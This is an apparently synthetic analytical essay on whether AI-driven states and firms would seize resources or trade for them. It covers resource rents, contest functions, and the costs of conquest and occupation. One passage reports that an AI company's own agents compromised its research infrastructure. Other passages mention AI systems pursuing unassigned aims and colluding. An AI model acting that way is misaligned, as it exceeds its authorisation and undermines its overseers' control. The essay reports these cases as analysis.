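# Resource conflict and cooperation among AI-driven states and firms

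## The two predictions and the terms needed to compare them

States and firms have long competed for land, minerals and energy, and more recently for the chips and data centers that run artificial intelligence (AI). They mostly buy what they need. Sometimes they find a new source or a substitute, and occasionally a state takes what it wants by force. Writers on AI disagree about how the mix of these methods will change as machines take over more of the work.

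The disagreement concerns AI-driven actors, meaning states or firms whose production, decisions or use of force depend mostly on AI systems. An AI-driven firm could be a mining company in which software plans the digging, drives the trucks and negotiates the sales. An AI-driven state could be a country whose factories and air defenses run almost without people. No state fits that description today. If some eventually do, they could compete mainly by seizing resources, or they could find that they gain more from trade and agreement.

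### Seizure or agreement

The seizure prediction starts from the fact that human work earns a large part of a rich country's income and is hard to steal. An invader who captures a city of engineers and surgeons has to make them work, and they can flee, strike or do the job badly, while the trade they used to supply stops. If AI does the same jobs for little more than the price of chips and electricity, wages fall toward that price, and most income comes from owning things such as farmland, copper deposits, hydropower sites and data centers. An invader can take those and run them with copies of its own AI systems, so it loses little if the former owners are gone. On this view, the strong leave the weak alone today largely because human work is valuable, and they will have less reason to do so as that value falls.

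According to the agreement prediction, property will be worth having, but war will be a bad way to get it. Fighting destroys some of what is being fought over, weapons cost money that could have gone into production, and the attacker may lose. Trade avoids these problems, and it could become more rewarding as AI gives each side more to sell. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of a vast expansion in total resources also makes a secure share worth more than a risky attempt to seize most of them. Incentives would then favor a deal even between actors who distrust each other.

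The two predictions are mostly about different quantities, so their supporters can easily argue without addressing each other's claims. One is about what wealth consists of and how much of it would survive being taken by force. The other is about how much the parties would lose by fighting and how much they could gain peacefully. For example, land could become far more valuable while war stayed ruinous.

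A hypothetical example shows how the two predictions are related. Suppose a state wants a neighbor's ore deposit worth 100. It has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 30, so attacking is worth 50 minus 30, or 20, on average. Buying the ore would leave it 25 better off after paying for it, so it buys. If the deposit's value doubles and nothing else changes, attacking is worth 70, which is more than buying, and the state has a reason to invade. But the other values would probably change too. A richer deposit is worth defending more heavily, which raises the cost of war, and the gain from buying might also grow. Most of the dispute is over how these other values would change.

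By late 2026 one premise is partly met and two remain forecasts. AI now does a substantial share of research work. The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, but it also describes people as still central to the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried the newest models on its own office tasks, none met its standard for employees. Cheap human labor is still a forecast. Labor's share of US business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), yet hourly pay rose faster than prices over the year. Explosive growth is also still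 a forecast. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in that quarter, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, credits part of that to spending on AI infrastructure.

### Making, trading and taking

A household that needs firewood can cut its own, buy some from a neighbor, or take the neighbor's by force. Economists call these production, exchange and appropriation. Appropriation means getting resources by force or the threat of force, so it still counts if the neighbor hands over the wood because he feels threatened.

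Production increases the amount of wood. Exchange moves existing wood to the household that wants it more and leaves both sides better off than they would be without trading, an improvement called the gains from trade. Appropriation also only moves wood, but it diverts effort from production in ways that are easy to miss. The sons who take the wood could have spent the afternoon chopping more, and the neighbor puts up a fence and buys a dog to prevent another theft. Spending on the means to seize or defend resources is called arming, and it uses up effort on both sides even in years when nobody steals anything.

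Goods also differ in whether many people can use them at once. A sandwich is a rival good, because when one person eats it, nobody else can. A recipe is non-rival, because any number of cooks can use it at the same time. A trained AI model is like the recipe in that its owner can run thousands of copies, and one copy takes nothing away from another. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the growing importance of non-rival goods as one reason to expect less conflict. This is a valid reason, but a limited one, because each running copy needs a chip and electricity, which are rival goods. Non-rival goods also aren't always freely available. A cook can keep a recipe secret and a competitor can steal it, although the cook still has the recipe after the theft, while a farmer whose field is stolen no longer has the field.

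A parking lot beside a stadium illustrates the next two terms, fixed factor and resource rent. On match days the owner charges $40 a car and spends $5 a car on attendants and lighting. Competitors cannot undercut the price because there is no more land beside the stadium. The lot is a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot be expanded quickly. The remaining $35 a car is a resource rent, the income from owning a fixed factor beyond the cost of using it.

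The seizure prediction depends on the $35 coming from the location. A gang that took over the lot would collect it from the first match. If the same gang took over a celebrated restaurant, it would have the kitchen but not the chef who draws the customers. In effect, the prediction is that AI will turn economies that now resemble the restaurant into ones that resemble the parking lot.

The word "quickly" in the definition matters because whether a factor is fixed can depend on the time period. Chips are a fixed factor this year because a new factory takes years to build, but manufacturers can make many more of them over ten years. An ore deposit does not grow over either period. An actor short of chips can therefore wait for supply to increase, which mostly doesn't help an actor short of land.

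The last pair of terms, zero-sum and positive-sum, describes whole situations. Two sisters who inherit one field are in a zero-sum situation when they divide it, since every acre for one is an acre less for the other. If one owns a tractor and the other a barn, and each can bring in a bigger harvest by sharing, the situation is positive-sum. A fixed supply of land doesn't imply that relations between landowners are zero-sum, though people often assume it does. If the sisters go to court over the field, they have to pay lawyers, and both would be better off with the same division and no legal bills. Fixed supply means that somebody must get less, but it doesn't settle whether fighting is a sensible way to decide who.

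A positive-sum deal can still fail if one side cares about relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's position instead of its own starting point. A sister who mainly wants to be richer than her sibling may refuse to lend the tractor, even though lending it would leave her better off. This motive can be rational for states, because a neighbor that gains more from trade can buy more weapons.

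### States, firms and AI systems acting for themselves

Predictions about "AI and conflict" can be about any of three actors. A government may use AI to run its economy and armed forces. A company may use AI to make products, set prices and secure supplies. Or an AI system may pursue aims that nobody gave it, perhaps against the wishes of the people who built it. Much of the argument over whether powerful AI would trade for resources or seize them began as a debate about whether AI systems of this third kind would spare humanity. People have since applied it to states and firms, sometimes without noticing the switch.

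Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "principal" to mean the person or organization for whom an AI agent acts. They point out that even if every principal has a faithful agent, principals who want incompatible things can still come into conflict. An AI planner that loyally serves an expansionist government makes that government better at expanding. Better control over AI therefore does not by itself prevent conflict between states, though it does address a different danger, that an agent will take what its principal never told it to take. The September installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a small-scale incident of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents, rather than a rival firm or government, had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

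Some reasoning about autonomous AI also applies to states and firms, particularly reasoning about what each side would lose by fighting and gain by winning, since fighting over a mine can ruin it no matter who wants it. Reasoning that depends on the AI's legal position or vulnerability needs more care. For instance, *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the existing legal order. It argues in part that violent expropriation is unattractive even when easy, because once it becomes normal, everyone fears being next. This argument applies well to companies that hold property under the same courts, but less well to states, since the strongest may have little reason to fear expropriation.

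That contrast comes from the main difference between firms and states, which is that firms have courts and police above them. Suppose a supplier takes payment for a shipment of lithium but keeps the lithium. The buyer can sue, a judge can order the supplier to pay, and if it refuses, officials can take the money from its bank account. Because suppliers know this, most deliver.

A state whose neighbor occupies its oil field has much weaker remedies. It can turn to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, but only if the neighbor has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court has no police, so if the neighbor ignores a judgment, the winning state can appeal to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In practice the oil field is an insecure resource, meaning that its division depends on relative military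 strength because no court can enforce ownership.

The same advantage in AI therefore leads firms and states to behave differently. A firm with much better AI than its competitor can outbid it for electricity, win its customers' attention, sign exclusive contracts with its suppliers or buy the company outright, but it cannot lawfully attack the competitor's warehouse with drones. Much of what it can lawfully do is still unpleasant for others. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Other diners can't get a table, though nobody has used force, and requiring deposits would probably end the practice. States have no authority above them to impose such a rule, so they would have to agree on one themselves and keep to it.

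The distinction is not always clear. Some firms operate where courts are weak or corrupt. Others persuade their own government to use its power abroad on their behalf, which turns the dispute into one between states. The authority that protects a firm's property can also restrict how the firm uses it. In 2026, for example, the US government restricted access to Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A leading AI company may become something between a private business and a strategic asset, and its conduct would then depend on which government it answers to as well as on its market.

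### Rivals that cooperate

Real relationships seldom sit at a single point on a scale from competition (the seizure prediction) to cooperation (the agreement prediction), because the parties usually do both. Hammond and colleagues observe that the parties' aims are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of strategic interactions. Apple has bought screens from Samsung for phones that compete with Samsung's own. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 while each built battleships in case of war with the other. These policies were compatible, since trade made both countries richer, the extra wealth paid for ships, and the ships offered protection if the partnership ended. A rise in trade between two AI-driven states would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that they had stopped preparing to fight.

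Cooperation can also harm those left out of it. When firms that should be competing agree to keep prices high, they cooperate at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation of this kind between AI systems collusion, and warn that such systems may learn it because it is profitable, even if their developers don't intend it. States can also cooperate at others' expense. In 1772 Prussia, Austria and Russia eased the tension among themselves by each annexing part of Poland. The agreement was successful if judged by relations among the three powers, but Poland lost nearly a third of its territory.

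## What becomes scarce when machines do most of the work

Economists commonly sort the recipients of an economy's income into workers, owners of reproducible capital and owners of fixed factors. Reproducible capital is anything that people or machines can make more of, such as trucks, robots, power plants and chips. At the parking lot beside the stadium, the attendants' wages are labor income, the payment for the lamps is capital income, and the $35 rent goes to the owner of a fixed factor.

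A whole economy becomes like the parking lot only if labor's share of income shrinks and the owners of fixed factors gain what labor loses. If the owners of machines gain it instead, the prediction of seizure is weaker, because an actor that can build robots cheaply has little reason to fight for someone else's. It has more reason to fight for a copper deposit, which it cannot build.

Economists who model full automation mostly agree that labor's share of income would fall. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At that price, firms would keep adding robots while the number of people stayed roughly the same. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that if AI can do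 every job, wages may hold steady at or below the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, but labor's share of a growing total income falls toward zero.

Resources start with a small share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it below 5% and see no appreciable rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell adds that the share would be much higher if it included urban land, because people pay so much to be near one another.

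### How the resource share could rise or fall

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is low for a bakery, which bakes hardly any more bread if it doubles its ovens but gets no more flour, so flour becomes the input worth owning. It is higher for a lettuce grower, who can harvest more from the same plot by adding shelves and lamps, so equipment partly replaces land.

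The standard formula treats the elasticity, written σ, as constant. Suppose the number of machines per unit of resource rises by a factor of m. The price of a unit of resource, relative to the earnings of a machine, then rises by a factor of m^(1/σ). But there are also m times as many machines for each unit of resource. Total resource income relative to total machine income therefore changes by a factor of

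k = m^(1/σ) ÷ m = m^((1−σ)/σ)

If resources start with a share s of income, their new share is s × k ÷ (1 − s + s × k).

In an economy where labor's share is already negligible, resources might earn 10 of every 100 dollars and machines the other 90. If machines grow tenfold while resources stay the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the relative price of resources rises a hundredfold. Resource income then rises tenfold relative to machine income, so the split goes from 10:90 to 100:90 and resources earn about 53%. If machines grow a hundredfold, the split becomes 1,000:90, and resources earn about 92%. With an elasticity of 2, the same hundredfold growth cuts resource income relative to machine income to a tenth of its earlier level, so the split becomes 1:90 and the resource share falls to about 1%.

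| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share, 10 times the machines | Resource share, 100 times the machines | Total output, 100 times the machines | Total resource income, 100 times the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 92% | 9 times the start | 84 times the start |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 63 times the start | 63 times the start |
| 2 | 3% | 1% | 83 times the start | 9 times the start |

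The premise that resources become everything is therefore eventually right if the elasticity stays below one. At exactly one, resources' share stays constant, and if the elasticity stays above one, the premise is wrong.

However, the last column shows that resource income grows in every row. Even with an elasticity of 2, resources earn nine times as much as before, because they have a tiny share of a much larger economy. Someone deciding whether to seize an ore deposit cares about its value, which a falling share doesn't reduce. The share does show how much other income could be lost if a war disrupts production.

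Even the best evidence on the elasticity is poor. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2019), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, reviewed the published estimates and found that most do not stand up to scrutiny. Their own evidence, from industrial energy use and farmland, suggests that other capital replaces natural resources only to a low or moderate degree. This points toward the top rows of the table, but the evidence comes from economies in which people did the inventing. A technique that doubles the use we get from each tonne of copper has the same effect in the formula as doubling the copper, and AI that speeds up research could find many such techniques.

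The time involved is just as uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment. It finds a doubling time of about a year, assuming no new technology beyond the automation itself. At that pace, machines would multiply a hundredfold in about seven years, compared with more than 150 years at 3% annual growth.

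### What economists have assumed

In most models of an automated economy, whether resources become scarce is an assumption, so the results are not independent evidence about it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) first simulates economies in which no input is in fixed supply. If machines can do every job within 20 years, output eventually grows 18% a year and wages collapse. In a milder scenario, machines never become able to do some jobs, and wages keep rising.

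Adding a fixed factor, described as minerals or matter, with a 10% share and an elasticity of exactly one changes even the milder scenario. Each new machine has fewer minerals to work with and adds less than the last, until the return on building more is too low to reward saving. Wages peak after about ten years, and growth eventually stops. The owners of minerals still get 10%, because an elasticity of one keeps their share fixed. The simulation also leaves out technological progress other than automation, which is why growth can stop altogether.

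Trammell and Korinek use the same elasticity but let technology improve. In their formula, once machines can do all the work, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. With progress of 1% a year and a 5% share for land, the economy grows 20% a year. Before automation, when about a third of income goes to machines and other capital, the same progress produces growth of about 1.5%. Growth can therefore be slower than it would be without a fixed factor and still be many times faster than today's.

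They also consider the case in which resources are hard to replace, so the resource share rises toward 100% and growth stalls, but they think resources are unlikely to limit growth this way in the foreseeable future. Trammell expects the share to approach 100% eventually, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though it may stay low for a long time first. This outcome is close to the seizure prediction's picture of wealth, but it would come much later.

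Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion, that owners of computing power end up with nearly all income. His main model has no separate land or minerals and assumes computing power can grow without bound. He says AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. But where the model covers physical work, "compute" includes both computing and energy, so some of the income it assigns to computing could go to the owners of power sites.

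The income from fixed factors also depends on what people want to buy. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a general-purpose resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. Suppose the economy has 100 units of the resource and uses 60 to make automated goods, leaving 40. AI then cuts the resources needed for each automated good by 90%. If people buy twice as many, production takes only 12 units, leaving 88, and land rents more than double as people bid with what they have saved. If they buy ten times as many, production still takes 60 units and rents don't change. If they buy even more, rents fall. More efficient production therefore raises land rents only if people don't spend all the savings on more automated goods.

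People may also spend money on service from other people. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks cut staff in favor of automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. If customers keep paying for human service, labor will keep some share of income, and that share is the hardest to take by force.

### Chips and fabrication plants

Korinek and Suh expect chips, and the fabrication plants ("fabs") that make them, to be bottlenecks only at first. Once supply catches up with demand, chips and fabs should earn no more than other capital.

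The supply of computing power has grown fast. According to estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, an increase of well over a hundredfold. By early 2026 the stock of chips could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the human brain. Spending on all information-processing equipment was still under 2% of US output in 2024, so it has room to grow.

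People disagree about whether chip factories could keep up with an economy that doubles every year. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that they would be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times. The author replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by starting more production at once, but admits to not having studied the industry in detail. The commenter's argument is strongest for the most advanced chips, which require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

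Chips can lose their value even if their number is fixed. In Song's model, if better software lets the same chips do more and more work while demand stays the same, the income from owning them falls almost to zero. The income lasts only if there is a hard cap on how much work the chips can do and demand exceeds that cap.

A captured data center could be useful for a while, if its power supply works and its owners haven't disabled it. But Trammell cites an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, they would be worth only about a third of their original value after a three-year war.

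Fabs are even harder to capture in working order. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the factories do depend on those suppliers. An attacker with very capable AI might replace the missing engineers, but it would still need spare parts and chemicals from foreign firms, whose governments could forbid the sale.

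### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, and expected that to more than double by 2030. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates faster growth in total energy demand, at 15% a year with AI compared with 2% without it. Demand would then double about every five years instead of every 35. Because the simulation assumes the 15% rate, it shows what such growth would require but not whether it will happen.

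Companies are now short mainly of grid connections. According to an opinion piece in Fair Observer, a county can deliver only so much reliable power before its transmission system needs a decade of upgrades. That limit constrains a company opening a data center next year much more than a state planning 20 years ahead.

Good places to generate power run out more gradually. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) treats the supply of prime wind and solar sites as fixed, so each further turbine or panel has to go somewhere less windy or sunny and produces less. Oil has a firmer limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust oil reserves. It therefore models economies that run on solar or nuclear power, which grow more slowly but still fast.

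The ultimate ceiling on energy use is far above current use. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people consume it. If demand grew 15% a year, it would reach that rate in about 60 years, unless someone raised the ceiling by collecting energy in space. The current electricity bottleneck therefore probably won't last, but electricity would become a lasting bottleneck some decades later if growth on this scale continued.

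A power plant can be hard to use even when it is easy to occupy. Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and by that September all six reactors had stopped generating. A plant needs cooling, a trained crew and a grid that can take its output. A river or a sunny plain is still there after a war, so an actor with its own robots could rebuild on the site, but it would then have to protect long power lines that a defender can easily cut.

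### Copper and rare earths

Mines produce roughly 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and data centers use only a small part of it. The larger demand would come from the motors, cables and power lines of an economy full of machines. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would require about as much new copper as people have ever mined.

Miners have already extracted much of the best copper ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. It estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock rather than in separate grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000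 times as much energy.

Long before then, buyers would switch to aluminum. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminum motors are about 1.3 times larger than copper ones. Aluminum ore is plentiful, so substitution limits how valuable a copper deposit can become. It also shifts some of the scarcity to electricity, since smelting a tonne of aluminum takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

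The same analysis finds that, for minerals as a whole, poorer ores would slow growth very little, lengthening the doubling time of its fast-growing economy by about a week. That estimate is more convincing for the first few doublings than for later ones, when copper ore grades approach the 0.1% barrier.

Korinek and Suh give rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, as an example of inputs that nobody can reproduce. But Trammell and Korinek note that these metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy to mine and refine them, they should not hold back growth permanently. The present difficulty is that most of the refining takes place in China. Other countries can build refineries within years, whereas a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production.

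A mineral deposit is a better target for seizure than a chip fab because fighting can wreck the pumps, crushers and processing plant but leaves the ore in the ground. An AI-driven state or firm could mine that ore with its own machines, so automation strengthens the case for seizure most clearly for mineral deposits. The income would still take years of repairs to arrive, and a rival's drones could interrupt it.

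### Land

AI's direct demand for land is modest. If solar farms had supplied all the electricity that data centers used in 2024, they would have covered about 1.7 million acres, or under 2% of Montana, assuming seven acres per megawatt of capacity and average output at a fifth of capacity. Trammell gives a price of around $920 an acre for pasture there, so the land would cost about $1.5 billion, while the panels would cost more than a hundred times as much.

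Scarcity is concentrated in particular places. The Fair Observer piece describes permitted land near existing transmission lines as a fixed inventory, and notes that legal claims already cover most of the water in the arid American West. Governments could relieve part of this shortage by changing permits or building lines. Pueyo, in *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, argues more broadly that land is already cheap outside cities and coasts, and that cities will matter less to people who no longer commute to work. He also expects AI to make energy and raw materials nearly free, which assumes that solar farms and factories won't eventually compete for the same land.

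If growth continued long enough, that competition would make land the most lasting scarcity. Land is also the easiest of these assets to take in usable condition, because an army can ruin a field for a few seasons but rarely for good. For now, land that machines could use is cheap, and land is expensive mainly where people live. An invader who emptied Manhattan of its residents would remove most of what made the land there expensive.

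## When seizing resources pays better than producing or buying them

A copper deposit that survives a war in usable condition may still not be worth taking, because the owner will defend it, the attacker has to pay for weapons, and both must keep spending for as long as ownership is in doubt. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed much of the theory of these costs. Their basic models describe people or states that can produce things or take what others produce. The models don't cover AI, but we can use them to identify the quantities that AI would have to change before seizure became more attractive.

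### What it costs to contest a resource

Suppose two states claim the same gas field and no court can settle the matter, so each builds up its forces. A contest function is a formula that turns each side's arming into its share of a disputed prize, or its chance of winning all of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give the most widely used version:

p₁ = G₁^m ÷ (G₁^m + G₂^m)

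Here G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' spending on arms, p₁ is the first side's share, and m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much a small lead in arming raises a side's share. If one state spends twice as much as the other, it gets 59% of the gas when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 80% when m is 2. Decisiveness is low when luck strongly affects the result.

Each state wants to maximize its share of the prize minus its spending, or p₁V − G₁ for a prize worth V. It therefore keeps arming until one more dollar of weapons wins only one more dollar of gas. The gain from an extra dollar is

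V × m × G₁^(m−1) × G₂^m ÷ (G₁^m + G₂^m)²

Two identical states end up spending the same amount, G, which reduces this expression to mV ÷ 4G. Setting it equal to one dollar gives

G = mV ÷ 4

The result holds for any m up to 2. With a prize of 100 and m equal to 1, each state spends 25, receives half the gas and is left with 25. An enforceable equal split would give each 50. Neither state gains by disarming alone, because a state that cut its spending to 10 while its rival stayed at 25 would get only 29% of the gas and net about 19. When m is 2, each spends 50, so their combined spending on weapons equals the entire value of the field.

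The formula is a simplification. Ewerhart points out that it does not fit accounts of military practice, in which extra troops bring increasing returns while a side is outnumbered and declining returns once it outnumbers the enemy. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest function from data.

The model also predicts far more arming than we observe. In a version where all output can be seized and m is 1, each side spends half its resources on weapons. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) puts military spending at about 2.3% of world output in 2023. The model can match that figure if only about 5% of output can be seized, since each side then spends half that share on arms. Most output may be safe because it comes from human work, or because deterrence and law protect it. If human work is the main reason, automation would expose much more of the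 economy to seizure.

### Rich and poor rivals

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often narrow the gap with richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) cite Vietnam as an example of a small nation defeating a larger one.

In the model where all output is open to seizure, a state with resources of 140 and a state with 60 each spend 50 on arms when m equals 1. That is 36% of the rich state's resources and 83% of the poor state's. They produce 90 and 10 with what is left, and because their forces are equal, each ends up with 50. The poor state gives up most of its own production but gets 45 of the 90 that the rich state produces.

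Hirshleifer adds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side when conflict is decisive enough. If m is 2 in the same example, the poor state puts all 60 into weapons and still ends up with only about 33, compared with 41 for the rich state. AI could therefore change who benefits from a conflict by making its outcome less dependent on luck, even if the weapons cost the same.

### When neither side arms

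Under the formula above, two states can't both stay unarmed, because the first to buy a single gun takes everything. Other contest functions are less extreme. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* describes one in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' forces instead of their ratio, so a single gun gives only a slight advantage.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) uses a more general function relating arms to each side's share, and finds that two sides may choose not to arm even if they meet only once and nothing protects their property. This requires that small amounts of arming be ineffective and that the two sides be about equally productive. For example, if two equally productive sides share their joint output, moving the first 1% of a side's resources into arms must raise its share from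 50% to no more than 50.25%. Otherwise, the side gains more from its larger share than it loses from the drop in output.

The threshold is lower for a less productive side. If its resources account for only a fifth of joint output, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point makes arming worthwhile, because moving resources out of production sacrifices so little output. A state that AI has made very productive would therefore have a strong reason to keep producing, but a neighbor without AI might not. Skaperdas also finds that one side can dominate the other even when they cooperate, so the absence of arms does not imply a fair division.

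In the model from *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019), whether unarmed peace can last depends on how destructive war is, how much output is secure, and how resources are distributed at the start.

### The argument that AGI would make conquest pay

These models don't specify what the prize consists of, which is the subject of an argument about war after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. The argument responds to the economist Garett Jones, who suggested on social media that today's large differences in power are evidence against the fear that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. His reasoning was that powerful states mostly trade with weak ones because trade is so beneficial and war so costly, and an even more powerful actor might do the same.

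Under one argument for expecting seizure, restraint is more profitable only while most income comes from human work, which is harder to steal than property. AGI would make property the main source of income, so the winner of a war could take most of what it used to buy.

For example, the United States might be able to defeat Mexico's army today, but Mexico's land and minerals aren't worth the trouble of occupying a hostile country and losing a major trading partner. After AGI, the US could annex Mexico, kill its population, shut down its AI systems and install copies of American ones. The copies would do the work Mexicans used to do, so trade would continue at about the same level, and the US would also own the resources.

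The premise that property would become the main source of income is consistent with most economic models of full automation. The assumption that property would be easy to steal is much weaker. A mine can't be moved, but its owner can wreck the pumps, erase the control software and defend the site. Mexico would presumably have its own military AI. On the other hand, AI able to do every job could also do the jobs of soldiers and guards, which supports the argument but is missing from it.

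### A calculation with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a territory earns 100 a year, and a conqueror could keep 20% of wage income and 70% of property income. Taking and holding the territory costs 45 a year, with the cost of the invasion spread over the years of occupation, and the conqueror loses trade worth 10.

| Income from wages and property | Wage income kept | Property income kept | Cost of taking and holding | Lost trade | Result |
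|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 12 | 28 | 45 | 10 | −15 |
| 5 and 95 | 1 | 66.5 | 45 | 10 | +12.5 |
| 5 and 95, but only half the property income kept | 1 | 47.5 | 45 | 10 | −6.5 |

The first two rows differ only in the source of the income, and that alone makes conquest profitable. With these numbers, the break-even point for conquest is where property earns 70% of income. The argument's central mechanism is therefore arithmetically sound.

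However, the profit disappears if the cost of taking and holding the territory rises from 45 to 57.5, or if the invasion has a 20% chance of failing and the attacker bears the same costs either way. In the second case, the expected income of 54 would not cover the 55 in costs and lost trade.

Even if the result is positive, seizure makes sense only if it beats the alternatives. The attacker could instead spend the 45 on its own mines and power plants, or offer to buy the territory's output.

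### Attack and defense

The cost of taking territory depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues in detail that AGI would not give attackers easy victories. Commanders avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for example, depended on deceiving the Allies, who could have cut off the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might identify the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail. If Weisiger is right, there is a limit to how decisive AI can make a conflict.

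Modern firepower also makes it dangerous for an army to gather in one place. A defender can disperse its forces, hide them and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger concedes that an AGI might overcome these defenses with drone swarms or by making everything on the battlefield visible, but expects the other side to adapt. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming and netting. Because battles destroy equipment so quickly, factory output limits what even a superior army can do.

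That limit protects a large defender better than a small one. In a fully automated economy, military production would depend on a state's robot factories, minerals and power plants, and an attacker with ten times as much of each could lose far more drones and keep fighting. Weisiger also expects the gap between militaries that use AI well and those that don't to grow. Most of the arguments that defenders have the advantage concern wars between advanced militaries, so they apply less to a state with valuable ore and an outdated army.

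The contest function can include a built-in advantage for one side. Suppose the prize is 100, m is 1, and a defender who spends as much as the attacker has an 80% chance of winning. Each side then spends 16 instead of 25, and the defender nets 64 while the attacker nets 4. So stronger defenses would make seizure less attractive and save both sides money. If AI gave the attacker the same advantage, the attacker would net 64 and the defender 4.

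Cyberattacks could be a cheaper way to disable a defender. Weisiger thinks AI could be much better than people at finding weaknesses in software, but notes that it would have no reliable way into systems disconnected from outside networks. Still, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Isolation is also impractical for a power grid or a drone fleet that needs constant communication.

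### Holding what an army has taken

Occupying a country can cost more than invading it. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States between $4 trillion and $6 trillion. Under a rule of thumb in US military doctrine, fighting an insurgency takes about 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Mexico has about 130 million people, so fighting an insurgency there would take about 2.6 million soldiers or police officers, roughly twice the number of active-duty personnel in the US military.

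AI could reduce that number through surveillance and armed robots. More importantly, it could change what the occupier needs to control. An occupier who depends on people's work has to keep cities calm and businesses open, but one who wants copper needs a mine, a power supply and a route to a port, and can leave much of the country alone.

Weisiger doubts that better technology would solve the political problem. The US failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military strength, and people who suspect that friendly messages are AI propaganda may resist more fiercely. This is a strong objection to governing a population with AI. It applies less to extracting minerals from a thinly populated area, although residents could still sabotage a long pipeline. In the worst case, an occupier with no use for the residents may expel or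 kill them.

### Destruction

The calculation assumes that a conqueror keeps 70% of property income, but that percentage depends on how the war goes. *The Costs of Conflict* criticizes standard models for assuming that a war destroys the same proportion of the prize no matter how heavily the sides have armed. If heavier arming causes more destruction, a military buildup makes the prize less attractive as well as harder to win. But Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find that fighting can still be the better choice in a model where destruction increases with arms.

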